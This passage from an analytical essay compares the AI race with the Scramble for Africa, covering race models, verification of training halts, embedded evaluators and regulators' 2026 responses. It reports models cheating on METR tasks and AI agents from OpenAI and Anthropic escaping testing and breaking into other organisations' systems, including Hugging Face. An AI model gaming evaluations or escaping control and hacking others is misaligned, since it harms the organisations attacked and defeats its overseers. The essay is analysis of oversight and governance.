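If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.5 and the rival 1.2. If the leader knew only its own capability, it would choose a safety level of 0.75. Knowing both, it chooses 0.3. If it chose 0.5, its score would be 1.0, and the rival could win by cutting its own safety level to just under 0.2. The rival would prefer an almost 20 per cent chance of success to certain defeat, so the leader has to cut further. At 0.3, the rival can't get ahead even if it drops every precaution.

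Knowledge can also make the leader safer. If the leader learned that its rival's capability was only 0.4, it would choose complete safety instead of a safety level of 0.75. But averaged over all possible capabilities, the opposite effect is larger in this example. The table shows the chance of disaster for different numbers of teams, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with e = 1 and μ = 2.

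| Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The chance of disaster rises with the number of teams in every column. Enmity affects it about as much. If enmity (e) falls to 0.5 and every team knows all the capabilities, five teams have a 45 per cent chance of disaster, close to that for two teams that are bitter enemies.

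Adding teams can make the race safer in one case, when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a lot. With e = 0.5 and μ = 4, the chance of disaster is 4.7 per cent with two teams and 4.0 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks under these conditions, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

### What racers know about one another

In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers were close to the safest case, in which nobody knows anyone's capability. Researchers knew what resources they had, but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Developers know much more now, since anyone can test a rival's model as soon as it is released.

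The finding that knowledge is dangerous depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) again give two states a capability and a choice of safety, but the state with the higher score is only more likely to win. A parameter m, which they call decisiveness, controls how much more likely. If one state's score is 0.3 higher, it wins about 65 per cent of the time when m = 2 and about 86 per cent when m = 6.

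In the plotted case, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. Below that, a state gains too little from cutting corners to make a close race so reckless, and states that learn they are far apart still feel less pressure to cut them. Knowing no state's capability is at least as safe as knowing only one's own, whatever the value of m.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with historical examples. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed that the Soviet Union was ahead in a close race, and President Eisenhower gave the American satellite programme a higher priority. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race with its rivals. But secrecy also let the Americans imagine a missile gap, which Emery-Xu and colleagues count as a case where openness would have helped. These examples are consistent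 with the model but are only a weak test of it.

Leads at the AI frontier are currently short, and companies that came second have succeeded. This suggests that m is fairly low, so developers probably gain from knowing where their rivals stand. If a small lead could become permanent, m would be high, and finding out that a rival was close behind would be more dangerous.

Armstrong's teams also choose their safety level only once, so they can't use what they learn to enforce a promise. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Both firms risk disaster whenever the more advanced one gets ahead of safety research. When the risk is high enough, they can restrain each other without a government. But restraint is harder to sustain if the firms can hide new capabilities for a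 while, because a firm that speeds up can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

Gan considers a stronger condition than knowledge, in which every lab publishes its capability research immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and in the model all of them would slow to the pace that is best for them as a group. In practice, labs publish later and less completely, and foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

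### One racer more or fewer

In Gan's model, a lab will accept another month's delay only if it cuts the cumulative hazard by at least 5.0 percentage points with two labs, 8.3 with three and 10.6 with four. This threshold rises because each lab counts a smaller share of the danger as its own and has more rivals to take the prize from. The resulting chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two labs, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four or five.

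The 75 per cent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, to which Gan fitted the model, so these figures aren't forecasts. They are more useful for comparing policies. Removing one of three labs lowers the risk from 75 to 53 per cent, but a common rule that binds all three and maximises their joint payoff lowers it to 6 per cent. That rule would lengthen the most dangerous period from 18 months to 69, which is a lot to ask. Yet even a rule that allowed at most a year's delay would lower the risk to 47 per cent, slightly better than removing a lab.

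Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, ask when outside rules would help. In their model, a team that ignores safety works s times as fast as a careful one, but loses everything with probability p. When the prize is large and near, two reckless teams together do better than two careful ones if (1 − p)s is greater than 1. Careful development is therefore better for the group when

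p > 1 − 1/s.

But teams copy whatever works best for individual teams, and carefulness spreads only when p > 1 − 1/(3s). If s = 1.5, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Between them, teams become reckless even though they would all do better if they were all careful, so regulation helps. Above 78 per cent, teams are careful without regulation. Below 33 per cent, regulation would do them more harm than good.

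With more teams, the upper threshold rises and regulation is useful over a wider range, because a single reckless team can win the race. The advice against regulating low risks is less convincing. It is based only on the racers' gains and losses, so it doesn't apply to a disaster that would also hurt outsiders.

### Unequal racers

Racers may behave differently when some have more competitors than others. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, put Han's race on networks in which players compete only with their neighbours. When every player had the same number of neighbours, recklessness was about as common as before. When a few players had many neighbours and most had few, it was much less common. They suggest that regulators could concentrate on the well-connected minority. But their simulations had between 100 and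 1,024 players. Five frontier developers that all compete with one another look more like the evenly connected case, where the network made almost no difference.

Roussel and colleagues look at unequal strength instead. In their model, two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose between pausing and racing. Racing carries an assumed 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and the harm from a catastrophe can exceed the value of winning. If that harm is great enough, both states pause out of self-interest. If it is smaller, both may want to pause but fear that the other will race, or the frontrunner may pause while the laggard keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake. States that are nearly level are the most tempted to race, so two equal rivals can be more dangerous than a clear leader and a follower.

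Their paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence, and Leonard Dung also co-wrote *Against racing to AGI*. Still, the result is conditional on what governments believe, so a reader can accept it without thinking a moratorium likely. The limit to two players matters more. Roussel and colleagues defend it on the grounds that computing power and talent are concentrated, which is reasonable for states but doesn't do much to justify the limit when five companies are racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* makes the same simplification and concedes that private actors and smaller states may be racing too.

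### Late entrants

Germany's late entry in 1884 sped up the Scramble. The next year Britain declared a protectorate over Bechuanaland, now Botswana, largely to stop the Germans in South West Africa from linking up with the Boers of the Transvaal. Britain had previously shown little interest in most of that land.

Italy was a weaker newcomer that Britain found useful. In 1885 Britain encouraged Italy to occupy Massawa, on the Red Sea, because it preferred the Italians there to the French. Germany and Italy together ended up with less than a fifth of Africa, so their effect on when the other powers acted was large relative to their share of the land.

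DeepSeek had a similar effect on American developers. The company was founded in 2023, and in January 2025 it released its R1 model, which came close to OpenAI's best available reasoning model at a much lower price. Altman said a new competitor was invigorating and that OpenAI would bring forward some releases. This is roughly how Britain responded in Bechuanaland, though the evidence here is only one public remark and OpenAI had other reasons to hurry.

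Many newcomers have much less influence. Inflection AI, which started in 2022 and raised more than $1 billion, lost two of its three founders and most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024. A late AI company's main obstacle is raising enough money for chips, whereas a power arriving in Africa in 1900 would have found almost no land left.

A newcomer that stays behind may not add much danger. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, won't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe related work in which a wide gap between racers makes a race safer when enmity is low and more dangerous when enmity is high. By that reasoning, a new Chinese developer might worry Washington more than an equally capable French one.

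### Two rivals or several

The worst crises in the Scramble were mostly between two powers. Britain gave Portugal an ultimatum in 1890 and came close to war with France at Fashoda. France and Germany were the main opponents over Morocco in 1905 and 1911, although Britain's support for France made those crises more dangerous. These crises count against the idea that two rivals can agree most easily because they form only one pair, while five companies form ten and seven powers form 21.

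This is weaker evidence against small numbers than it looks. Most colonial disputes concerned a border between two powers, so most crises would have had two sides even if two-sided disputes were no more dangerous than others. Bargaining between the two powers also settled most of these disputes. Britain and Germany could divide East Africa in 1890 without asking Italy, because a border between two colonies rarely did a third power much harm.

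AI developers can't divide the danger in this way. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to slow down, they would still face the danger from whatever Google or DeepSeek built, and they would lose ground to both. The number of racers therefore matters more for an agreement on AI than it did for most agreements on African borders.

That number could be smaller because companies operate within states. Nearly all frontier developers are based in two countries, so an agreement between the two governments could cover most of the field if each could bind its own companies. In 1890 the German government could give up Peters's claim to Buganda by signing an agreement, because the claim was worthless without the government's support.

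## Checking claims and checking restraint

Governments that divide territory or agree to slow down may need to find out whether a rival's claim is real, how strong the rival is, or whether it is keeping a promise to hold back. In the Scramble, most arguments were about whether claims were real. AI developers seldom doubt that a rival's model exists, but they find it much harder to judge how capable it is, and harder still to confirm that the rival has stopped training a better one.

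### Articles 34 and 35

The Berlin Act of 1885 covered new claims in two articles. Article 34 required a power that took a new possession on the African coast, or declared a protectorate there, to notify the other signatories so that they could raise any claims of their own. Article 35 required powers to establish enough authority in the coastal regions they occupied to protect existing rights and, where the powers had agreed on it, free trade and transit. The rule of effective occupation grew out of this requirement. Under that rule, a claim counts only where the claimant exercises real authority, but Article 35 itself did not say that a power would lose a territory it failed to govern.

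European powers had already claimed most of the coast by then, and neither article covered the interior. Britain also had protectorates excluded from Article 35, because it did not want to run a full administration everywhere it had promised protection. A government could therefore declare a protectorate, send out a notice and do very little else. The Act appointed nobody to check whether notices were true, and African rulers, who had no part in the conference, received no notices.

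In October 1889 Italy sent the signatories of the Berlin Act a false notice under Article 34, claiming that a treaty signed at Wuchale that May gave it control of Ethiopia's foreign relations. The Italian text obliged the Ethiopian ruler, Menelik II, to deal with other powers through Italy, but the Amharic text only allowed him to. Menelik learned of Italy's claim when Britain and Germany answered his letters by referring him to Rome. In 1891 Britain agreed boundaries with Italy that placed most of Ethiopia in the Italian sphere. Menelik denounced the treaty in 1893, and the dispute led to the war that Italy lost at Adwa.

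### What counted as proof

Claimants usually relied on treaties, flags and forts. Treaties were easy to produce, and some agents carried printed forms with blanks for the names. Lugard, who made treaties for the Imperial British East Africa Company, wrote in his diary that no man who understood the company's form would sign it. In one of the treaties that Carl Peters collected in 1884, Mangungo of Msovero hands over his territory "with all its civil and public appurtenances", a phrase from German law that Mangungo is unlikely to have used.

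Other treaties left out promises the agents had made aloud. In 1888 Lobengula, king of the Ndebele, granted Cecil Rhodes's agents the right to all the minerals in his kingdom. According to the missionary who interpreted, the agents had said they would bring no more than ten white men to dig. The written concession contained no such limit. Lobengula disowned it the next year, but Britain granted Rhodes's company a charter anyway.

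European governments could have examined these documents more closely. They probably held back partly because questioning a rival's treaties invited questions about their own.

### Why the rule sent soldiers inland

In 1886 Portugal drew up a map that claimed a belt of land from Angola to Mozambique. Lord Salisbury replied the next year that the signatories of the Berlin Act had accepted in principle that a claim in Africa required real occupation. This rule was stricter than Britain had wanted at Berlin, and he was applying it to land that Article 35 did not cover. He also would not accept old discoveries or abandoned forts as proof.

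Portugal then tried to occupy the land. Late in 1889 a force under Alexandre de Serpa Pinto fought the Makololo in what is now Malawi, where a British official had just declared a protectorate. In January 1890 Britain demanded that the Portuguese withdraw, and they did, because Britain had the stronger navy. Portugal had lost the earlier argument because it had no men on the ground, but sending them did not secure the territory.

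Borgu, on the present border of Benin and Nigeria, is a clearer case of occupation counting for more than treaties. The Royal Niger Company claimed the whole area through a treaty with the ruler of Bussa, but the French argued that the king of Nikki was his superior. In November 1894 Lugard, by then working for the company, obtained a treaty at Nikki about two weeks before a French expedition arrived. The French said the wrong people had signed it and made a treaty of their own. In 1897 French troops occupied both towns. Joseph Chamberlain responded by having Britain's new force set up posts among the French ones. When the two governments settled the border in June 1898, France kept Nikki and Britain got Bussa.

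In the earlier example, a claim that needs a garrison instead of a treaty makes sense only if a rival is more than two-thirds likely to come first, so a strict rule should lead governments to make fewer claims to land they don't much want. But it also exposes their existing claims that rest only on treaties to any rival that sends soldiers. A government that had been content with a treaty will send its own soldiers first if it thinks a rival is more than two-thirds likely to send some, and both may end up paying for posts that neither wanted.

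Historians disagree about how much the rule mattered. Sybil Crowe, in her 1942 history of the conference, thought the rule had little practical effect because little unclaimed coast remained. Simon Katzenellenbogen, in *It Didn't Happen at Berlin*, and Matthew Craven put more weight on bilateral agreements made before and after the conference. Wm. Roger Louis and Prosser Gifford grant some of this but maintain that the Act affected the course of the partition. Borgu and the Portuguese case suggest that the rule mattered inland as an argument, although it had no legal force there. It can't have been the main reason for sending soldiers, since French troops were advancing inland from Senegal before the conference met.

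### Paper claims on the power grid

The closest AI counterpart to a paper claim is probably a speculative request for electricity, though this comparison is an inference. A developer considering a data centre can apply for large grid connections at several sites, then build at one or sell its place in the queue. KUT News reported in *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals. Will it make a difference?* (August 2026) that the queue in Texas was about 474 gigawatts. Demand on the Texas grid peaked at about 85 gigawatts in 2023, so developers cannot build most of these projects any time soon.

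Regulators and utilities now ask for evidence that a project is real. A 2025 Texas law requires new users of 75 megawatts or more to pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, show a legal right to the site, put up financial security and disclose any similar request elsewhere in the state. Federal rules for new power plants have also shifted since 2023, from "first come, first served" to "first ready, first served".

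The size of the payment matters. Suppose an applicant for 100 megawatts sees a 5 per cent chance of selling its place in the queue for $20 million. The application is worth $1 million on average, so a $100,000 fee won't deter the applicant. A deposit of $50,000 per megawatt would total $5 million. If the applicant forfeits it whenever the sale falls through, the average forfeit is $4.75 million, which is more than the $1 million it expects from a sale.

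Ohio's experience suggests that such rules work. In 2025 the utility AEP Ohio began requiring large new data centres to pay for at least 85 per cent of the power they had asked for, for up to 12 years, whether they used it or not. Its list of requests fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Some of the dropped projects may have been genuine, but their developers could not afford the new terms.

These rules create a mild version of the problem in Borgu. A company may buy land and order equipment early to keep its place, and a rich company can afford more deposits than a poor one. But a regulator can cancel an application that fails the test, whereas no one had authority over Britain and France.

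### What outsiders can see of an AI project

Large data centres are easy to find because they show up in satellite images and planning documents, and they need substations and cooling equipment. Only a few manufacturers make advanced chips. An analyst can estimate how much computing a site could do from the power it uses. One of Nvidia's H100 chips needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts once cooling and networking are included, so a 100-megawatt site could run about 70,000 of them.

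It is much harder to tell what the chips are being used for, because the same site could be used to answer customers' questions or to train a new model. An improved training method may not need a new building, and a researcher can remember it and use it at another company.

Errors in reading these signs could be dangerous. Suppose one site in twenty is running a banned project, and a monitoring system flags 90 per cent of the banned projects and 10 per cent of the harmless ones. Only about a third of the flagged sites would then be breaking the rules. An inspector who can visit the sites can usually tell which ones are, but a state that relies on the threat of sabotage may have no such check.

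Even a tester with access to a model can struggle to measure its capability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (June 2026) gave estimates of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. Counting cheating as failure lowers the estimate and counting it as success raises it, and neither is obviously right, because a model that cheats might also have been able to finish the task honestly. METR did not consider the figures robust.

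At Fashoda, Kitchener could count Marchand's soldiers. A government that wanted to know how far ahead a rival's AI was would have to work with estimates that differ by a factor of more than twenty, and the rival might not have released its best system. More precise estimates would help enforce an agreement, but in some models of a race they also make the racers less careful.

### Verifying a halt

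*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how governments might check whether a promise to stop is being kept. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Their draft treaty would start with the United States and China and could last for decades.

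The treaty would limit training computation, measured in FLOP (basic arithmetic operations). It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model. A country could do a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP only after reporting the code, the data and the expected computation. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing at the site, and it could use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. Further training of existing models would be limited to 10²³ FLOP.

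Inspectors can't verify these limits unless they know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into declared facilities. It would submit a register of the chips' locations, types and serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. It would also give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and destroy old ones only under supervision.

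The cut-off of 16 chips follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s at full speed would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a small hidden cluster couldn't do much quickly. But a 100-megawatt site with 70,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed could pass 10²⁴ in about ten hours, so yearly inspections would be too infrequent. Scher and colleagues therefore want inspectors to have continuous physical access to the chips at first. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might do some of this work later, but nobody has reliable ones yet. The treaty also allows challenge inspections of suspected sites, and each government would keep using its own satellites and intelligence services.

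Better algorithms would gradually undermine all of this. The computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need less than 4 × 10²² in three years, and 16 H100s could train it in under a month. The treaty would therefore restrict research on frontier AI as well. There are probably thousands or tens of thousands of relevant researchers, and governments would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. This is the least convincing part of the plan, because inspectors would have to detect ideas. It is also hard to drop, because without it the limits on chips would have to keep tightening until they covered home computers.

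Scher and colleagues acknowledge other gaps. Nobody knows how much computation makes a model dangerous, so the thresholds are guesses. A new method that needed few chips could fall outside the system. Verification could leak secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers over researchers and computing. Because countries would keep their chips, a country that openly broke the agreement might build superintelligence before the others could stop it. They also concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

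The plan has better precedents in arms control than in the Scramble. Under the START I treaty of 1991, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the locations of their strategic weapons. But new ideas can make the same computing hardware three times as effective for AI each year, and missiles don't improve that quickly.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Checking in 2026 was far more modest. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026) that the voluntary White House accord of 29 September covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, notes that the accord left open who would pay the evaluators, what access they would get and whom they would report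 to.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already given METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. But outsiders had often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a company may use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it. Testing the model also can't show whether the company monitors it properly. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, because it wants to become an embedded evaluator, one that works inside a company with access like an employee's. Still, the attack on Hugging Face did begin during internal testing.

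The companies were less keen to let evaluators publish. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed evaluators' independence in September, but on 5 October they were still seeking strict editorial control over the evaluators' reports, according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. They worried that evaluators might take trade secrets to a competitor. Anthropic disputed part of this account, and OpenAI denied that it wanted to approve the full text of reports.

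On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) a fairly strong arrangement under which METR would get employee-like access and publish its own risk assessments. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that the researchers received company laptops and office space. Anthropic gave up its right to block METR's reports but can ask METR to remove narrow categories of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may tell readers what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed with the removal. Other evaluators get less, and those in the lowest of three tiers, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

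OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. In October, OpenAI had dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information. According to Formosa Deportiva, two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this.

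Inspectors can be useful even when the party they inspect appoints them. In 1904 Leopold appointed a commission of inquiry into abuses in the Congo, and the next year it largely confirmed what his critics had said. His government published the report but withheld the witnesses' testimony for decades. One inference is that an inspector's right to publish matters at least as much as who appoints the inspector.

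Embedded evaluators could also help check restraint. METR's researchers, for instance, might be able to tell whether Anthropic was really delaying its next training run, whereas outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's own statements about its pauses earlier in the year. But the accord covers no Chinese company, so Washington can't use it to check whether a Chinese developer is holding back.

### Washington and Beijing

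The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but they have not agreed to inspect each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews, gives both sides' wording of their September agreement. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and Beijing called them an "AI Dialogue". Otherwise the two texts nearly match, unlike the two versions of the Treaty of Wuchale. Both provide for talks on risks and benefits and for a channel to report incidents.

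Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared methods would make test results easier to compare, but each government would still be testing its own country's models.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a Chinese state media report, Xi called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control. Three days before the meeting, the United States had restricted Chinese customers' remote access to advanced chips. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough at the summit.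 The presidents were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

Bessent did announce one substantive understanding the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying the presidents agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this. Even a written promise would be very hard to verify, because a government could show inspectors a weapon that waits for a human order, then change the software after they left.

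## Those outside the race

Britain and Germany quarrelled over African territory for thirty years before 1914 without fighting each other for any of it. They could usually settle because each could offer the other land that belonged to neither, and the people who lived there suffered most of the harm.

Suppose two powers want the same region, which is worth 10 to each. Each has an even chance of winning a war for it and would lose 8 in the fighting, so war is worth 5 − 8 = −3 to each on average. Both do far better if one keeps the region and helps the other take a second region worth 6. Now suppose the inhabitants lose 30 from the two transfers. The powers and the inhabitants together lose 14 (10 + 6 − 30 = −14), but the two governments still sign the deal because neither counts the inhabitants' loss.

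### The Heligoland–Zanzibar treaty

By 1890 British and German claims overlapped in several parts of East Africa. Lord Salisbury wanted to keep Germany away from Zanzibar and the sources of the Nile. Leo von Caprivi, who had just replaced Bismarck as chancellor, wanted better relations with Britain. He also wanted Heligoland, a British island of less than a square mile in the North Sea, because it lay off German naval ports and the canal Germany was digging at Kiel. On 1 July the German government gave up Buganda and agreed to the following exchanges.

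| Place | What the governments agreed | The people there |
|---|---|---|
| Heligoland | Britain gives it to Germany. | About 2,000 islanders had no vote, but kept exemptions from some taxes and from conscription. |
| Zanzibar and Pemba | Germany accepts a British protectorate. | Sultan Ali bin Said had accepted British protection in June but was not a party to the treaty. |
| The coast around Dar es Salaam | Britain will press the sultan to give it up to Germany. | The sultan received 4 million marks. |
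| Witu, in modern Kenya | Germany hands its protectorate to Britain. | Sultan Ahmed had sought German protection in 1885. By 1890 Fumo Bakari had succeeded him. |
| The Caprivi Strip, in modern Namibia | Britain accepts it as German. | Lewanika, king of the Lozi, claimed authority over part of it. |

Ahmed had wanted German protection against Zanzibar, but Germany was now handing his successor to Britain, Zanzibar's new protector. In September people in Witu killed a German settler and several of his companions. In October a British naval force burned the town. Lewanika had signed an agreement with Cecil Rhodes's company on 27 June, believing that it put him under Queen Victoria's protection. Four days later Britain agreed to give Germany a strip of land to his south. Germany wanted the strip as a route to the Zambezi and the east coast, but Victoria Falls blocks the river a short way downstream.

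France objected to Britain's new protectorate over Zanzibar because the two countries had promised in 1862 to respect the sultan's independence. In August 1890 Britain settled the objection by recognising a French protectorate over Madagascar and a French sphere stretching south from Algeria towards the Niger and Lake Chad. Madagascar's own government did not accept the protectorate, and French troops conquered the island in 1895.

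Heligoland is a partial exception, because Britain gave up its own territory there. The two governments didn't consult the islanders either, but they did give them concessions. The Africans affected by these exchanges got little or nothing, apart from the money paid to the sultan.

### Leopold as broker

No African state was represented at the Berlin Conference. The American delegate, John Kasson, suggested that a power taking new territory should need the voluntary consent of the people living there. The conference recorded his suggestion but did not adopt it. The powers promised to watch over the "preservation of the native tribes", but had no better means of enforcing this than of enforcing their rules on new claims.

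Leopold gained the Congo through the negotiations although he had very little power. Belgium was small and neutral, and most of its politicians didn't want a colony. His advantage was that he was nearly everyone's second choice. France preferred him to Britain or Portugal. Britain had backed Portugal, but when that failed it preferred him to France. Bismarck wanted an open market and didn't much care who ran it. He had written "swindle" beside Leopold's promises to end the slave trade, but he recognised Leopold's Association in November 1884.

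The right of first refusal on the Congo that Leopold had given France in April 1884 helped him only because he was weak. The same promise from a strong owner would have worried nobody, because a sale would have been unlikely. Since Leopold looked likely to fail, he could ask Britain and Germany to support him to keep the Congo out of French hands, while France hoped to take it over. In February 1885 he settled his borders by giving France the Kouilou–Niari valley and Portugal the south bank of the river's mouth. His agents had little control over most of what he kept.

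Leopold's officials later set rubber quotas for villages. Soldiers took women hostage until the men brought in enough rubber. To prove they hadn't wasted cartridges, soldiers cut off the hands of people they had shot, and some also mutilated living people.

Nobody counted the population in 1885, so the death toll is very uncertain. Estimates of the fall in population under Leopold range from 1.2 million to 10 million. The highest is based on a Belgian commission's suggestion in 1919 that the population had halved, and on counts of about 10 million in the 1920s. All these estimates include killings, deaths from disease and famine, and births that didn't happen. These causes are hard to separate, because people who were hiding from soldiers or gathering rubber couldn't farm, and hungry people were more likely to die of sleeping sickness.

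### African rulers and European rivals

African rulers also tried to use the rivalry, and Menelik II of Ethiopia was the most successful. He took rifles and a loan from Italy while they were on good terms. He also bought weapons through the French ports on the Red Sea coast, and France was glad for Italy and Britain to have a stronger neighbour. By the time Italy went to war with him, he had a large army with modern rifles, including some from Italy.

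At Adwa on 1 March 1896, between 73,000 and 100,000 Ethiopian troops fought fewer than 18,000 on the Italian side and killed about 6,000 of them. Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence that October. By the end of 1897, Britain and France had also signed treaties with Emperor Menelik II as an equal.

Menelik was partly a competitor in the race himself. In 1891 he wrote to the European powers that he would not stand by while distant countries divided Africa, and he conquered several of his neighbours, including the kingdom of Kaffa. European powers continued to bargain over Ethiopia without him even after his victory. In 1906 Britain, France and Italy agreed among themselves on their economic interests there.

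Samori Ture, who ruled a large state on the upper Niger, fought the French on and off from 1882 until they captured him in 1898. He bought breech-loading rifles through British Sierra Leone, and his blacksmiths learned to copy them. He paid partly with captives, so much of the burden of his resistance fell on other Africans. He also offered to put his country under British protection, but the British government didn't want to quarrel with France over him.

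The two cases suggest that rivalry helps an outsider only if one of the rivals gains from the outsider's survival. France had a reason to want a strong Ethiopia. Britain wanted Samori's trade but wanted a settlement with France more. The European powers also agreed in Brussels in 1890 to restrict sales of modern firearms across most of tropical Africa, although traders kept selling them.

In 1895, Rhodes's company wanted the land of Khama and two other rulers in Bechuanaland, and the colonial secretary, Joseph Chamberlain, was ready to hand it over. The three men sailed to Britain and toured the country with the help of missionaries, speaking to churches and temperance societies. Chamberlain then let them keep most of their land under direct British protection, in exchange for a strip for Rhodes's railway.

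### Governments above the developers

People who fear an AI company can also appeal to a government above it, though this comparison, like the others here between AI's outsiders and colonial ones, is an inference. In the Scramble, such appeals seldom worked. Britain could overrule Rhodes, but it was competing for the same land, and Khama's people had no vote in its elections. Leopold had no government above him in the Congo. The largest difference between the two cases is that a frontier developer answers to several governments, and many of the people it might harm elect those governments.

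The European Union has the most explicit powers. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

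The Commission began to use its powers after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) describes an investigation that raised the question of whether the EU's AI Act covers models that escape during testing. Lawyers disagree, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but it requires providers of the most powerful models to reduce serious risks from development. A regulator that can act only after release would act too late for some of these incidents.

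On 6 November the Commission sent both companies more questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said they had reported incidents as the Act requires, but the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that requests for information always come first and investigations could follow. So the October "investigation" was probably less formal than the word suggests.

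The EU can also ban a use outright. On 2 December it began prohibiting AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). Such a ban is much easier than stopping a frontier training run, because hardly anyone in government wants the banned product.

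In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, but it doesn't license AI models. In October it sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about safety incidents and safeguards. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic has told investors that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to its models. There is some precedent for strong remedies, as in 2021 the FTC made the photo company Everalbum delete algorithms it had developed with improperly obtained images.

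State governments have asked for more. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. In October eight other states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children* notes that Arkansas wants a court to halt testing of advanced models until OpenAI has adequate safeguards.

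California filed its own suit on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls OpenAI a public nuisance and wants it to give up profits from the practices he objects to. The suit would also force the company to monitor its agents and test them securely, and it seeks $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI accused the state of singling it out for a problem every major laboratory has found.

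By early December, the authorities had responded to the escaped agents with questions, subpoenas and lawsuits, which are weaker than an order to stop. But California sued OpenAI four months after the attack, whereas Leopold ran the Congo for eighteen years before Britain complained formally to the other powers.

### Governments that are racing too

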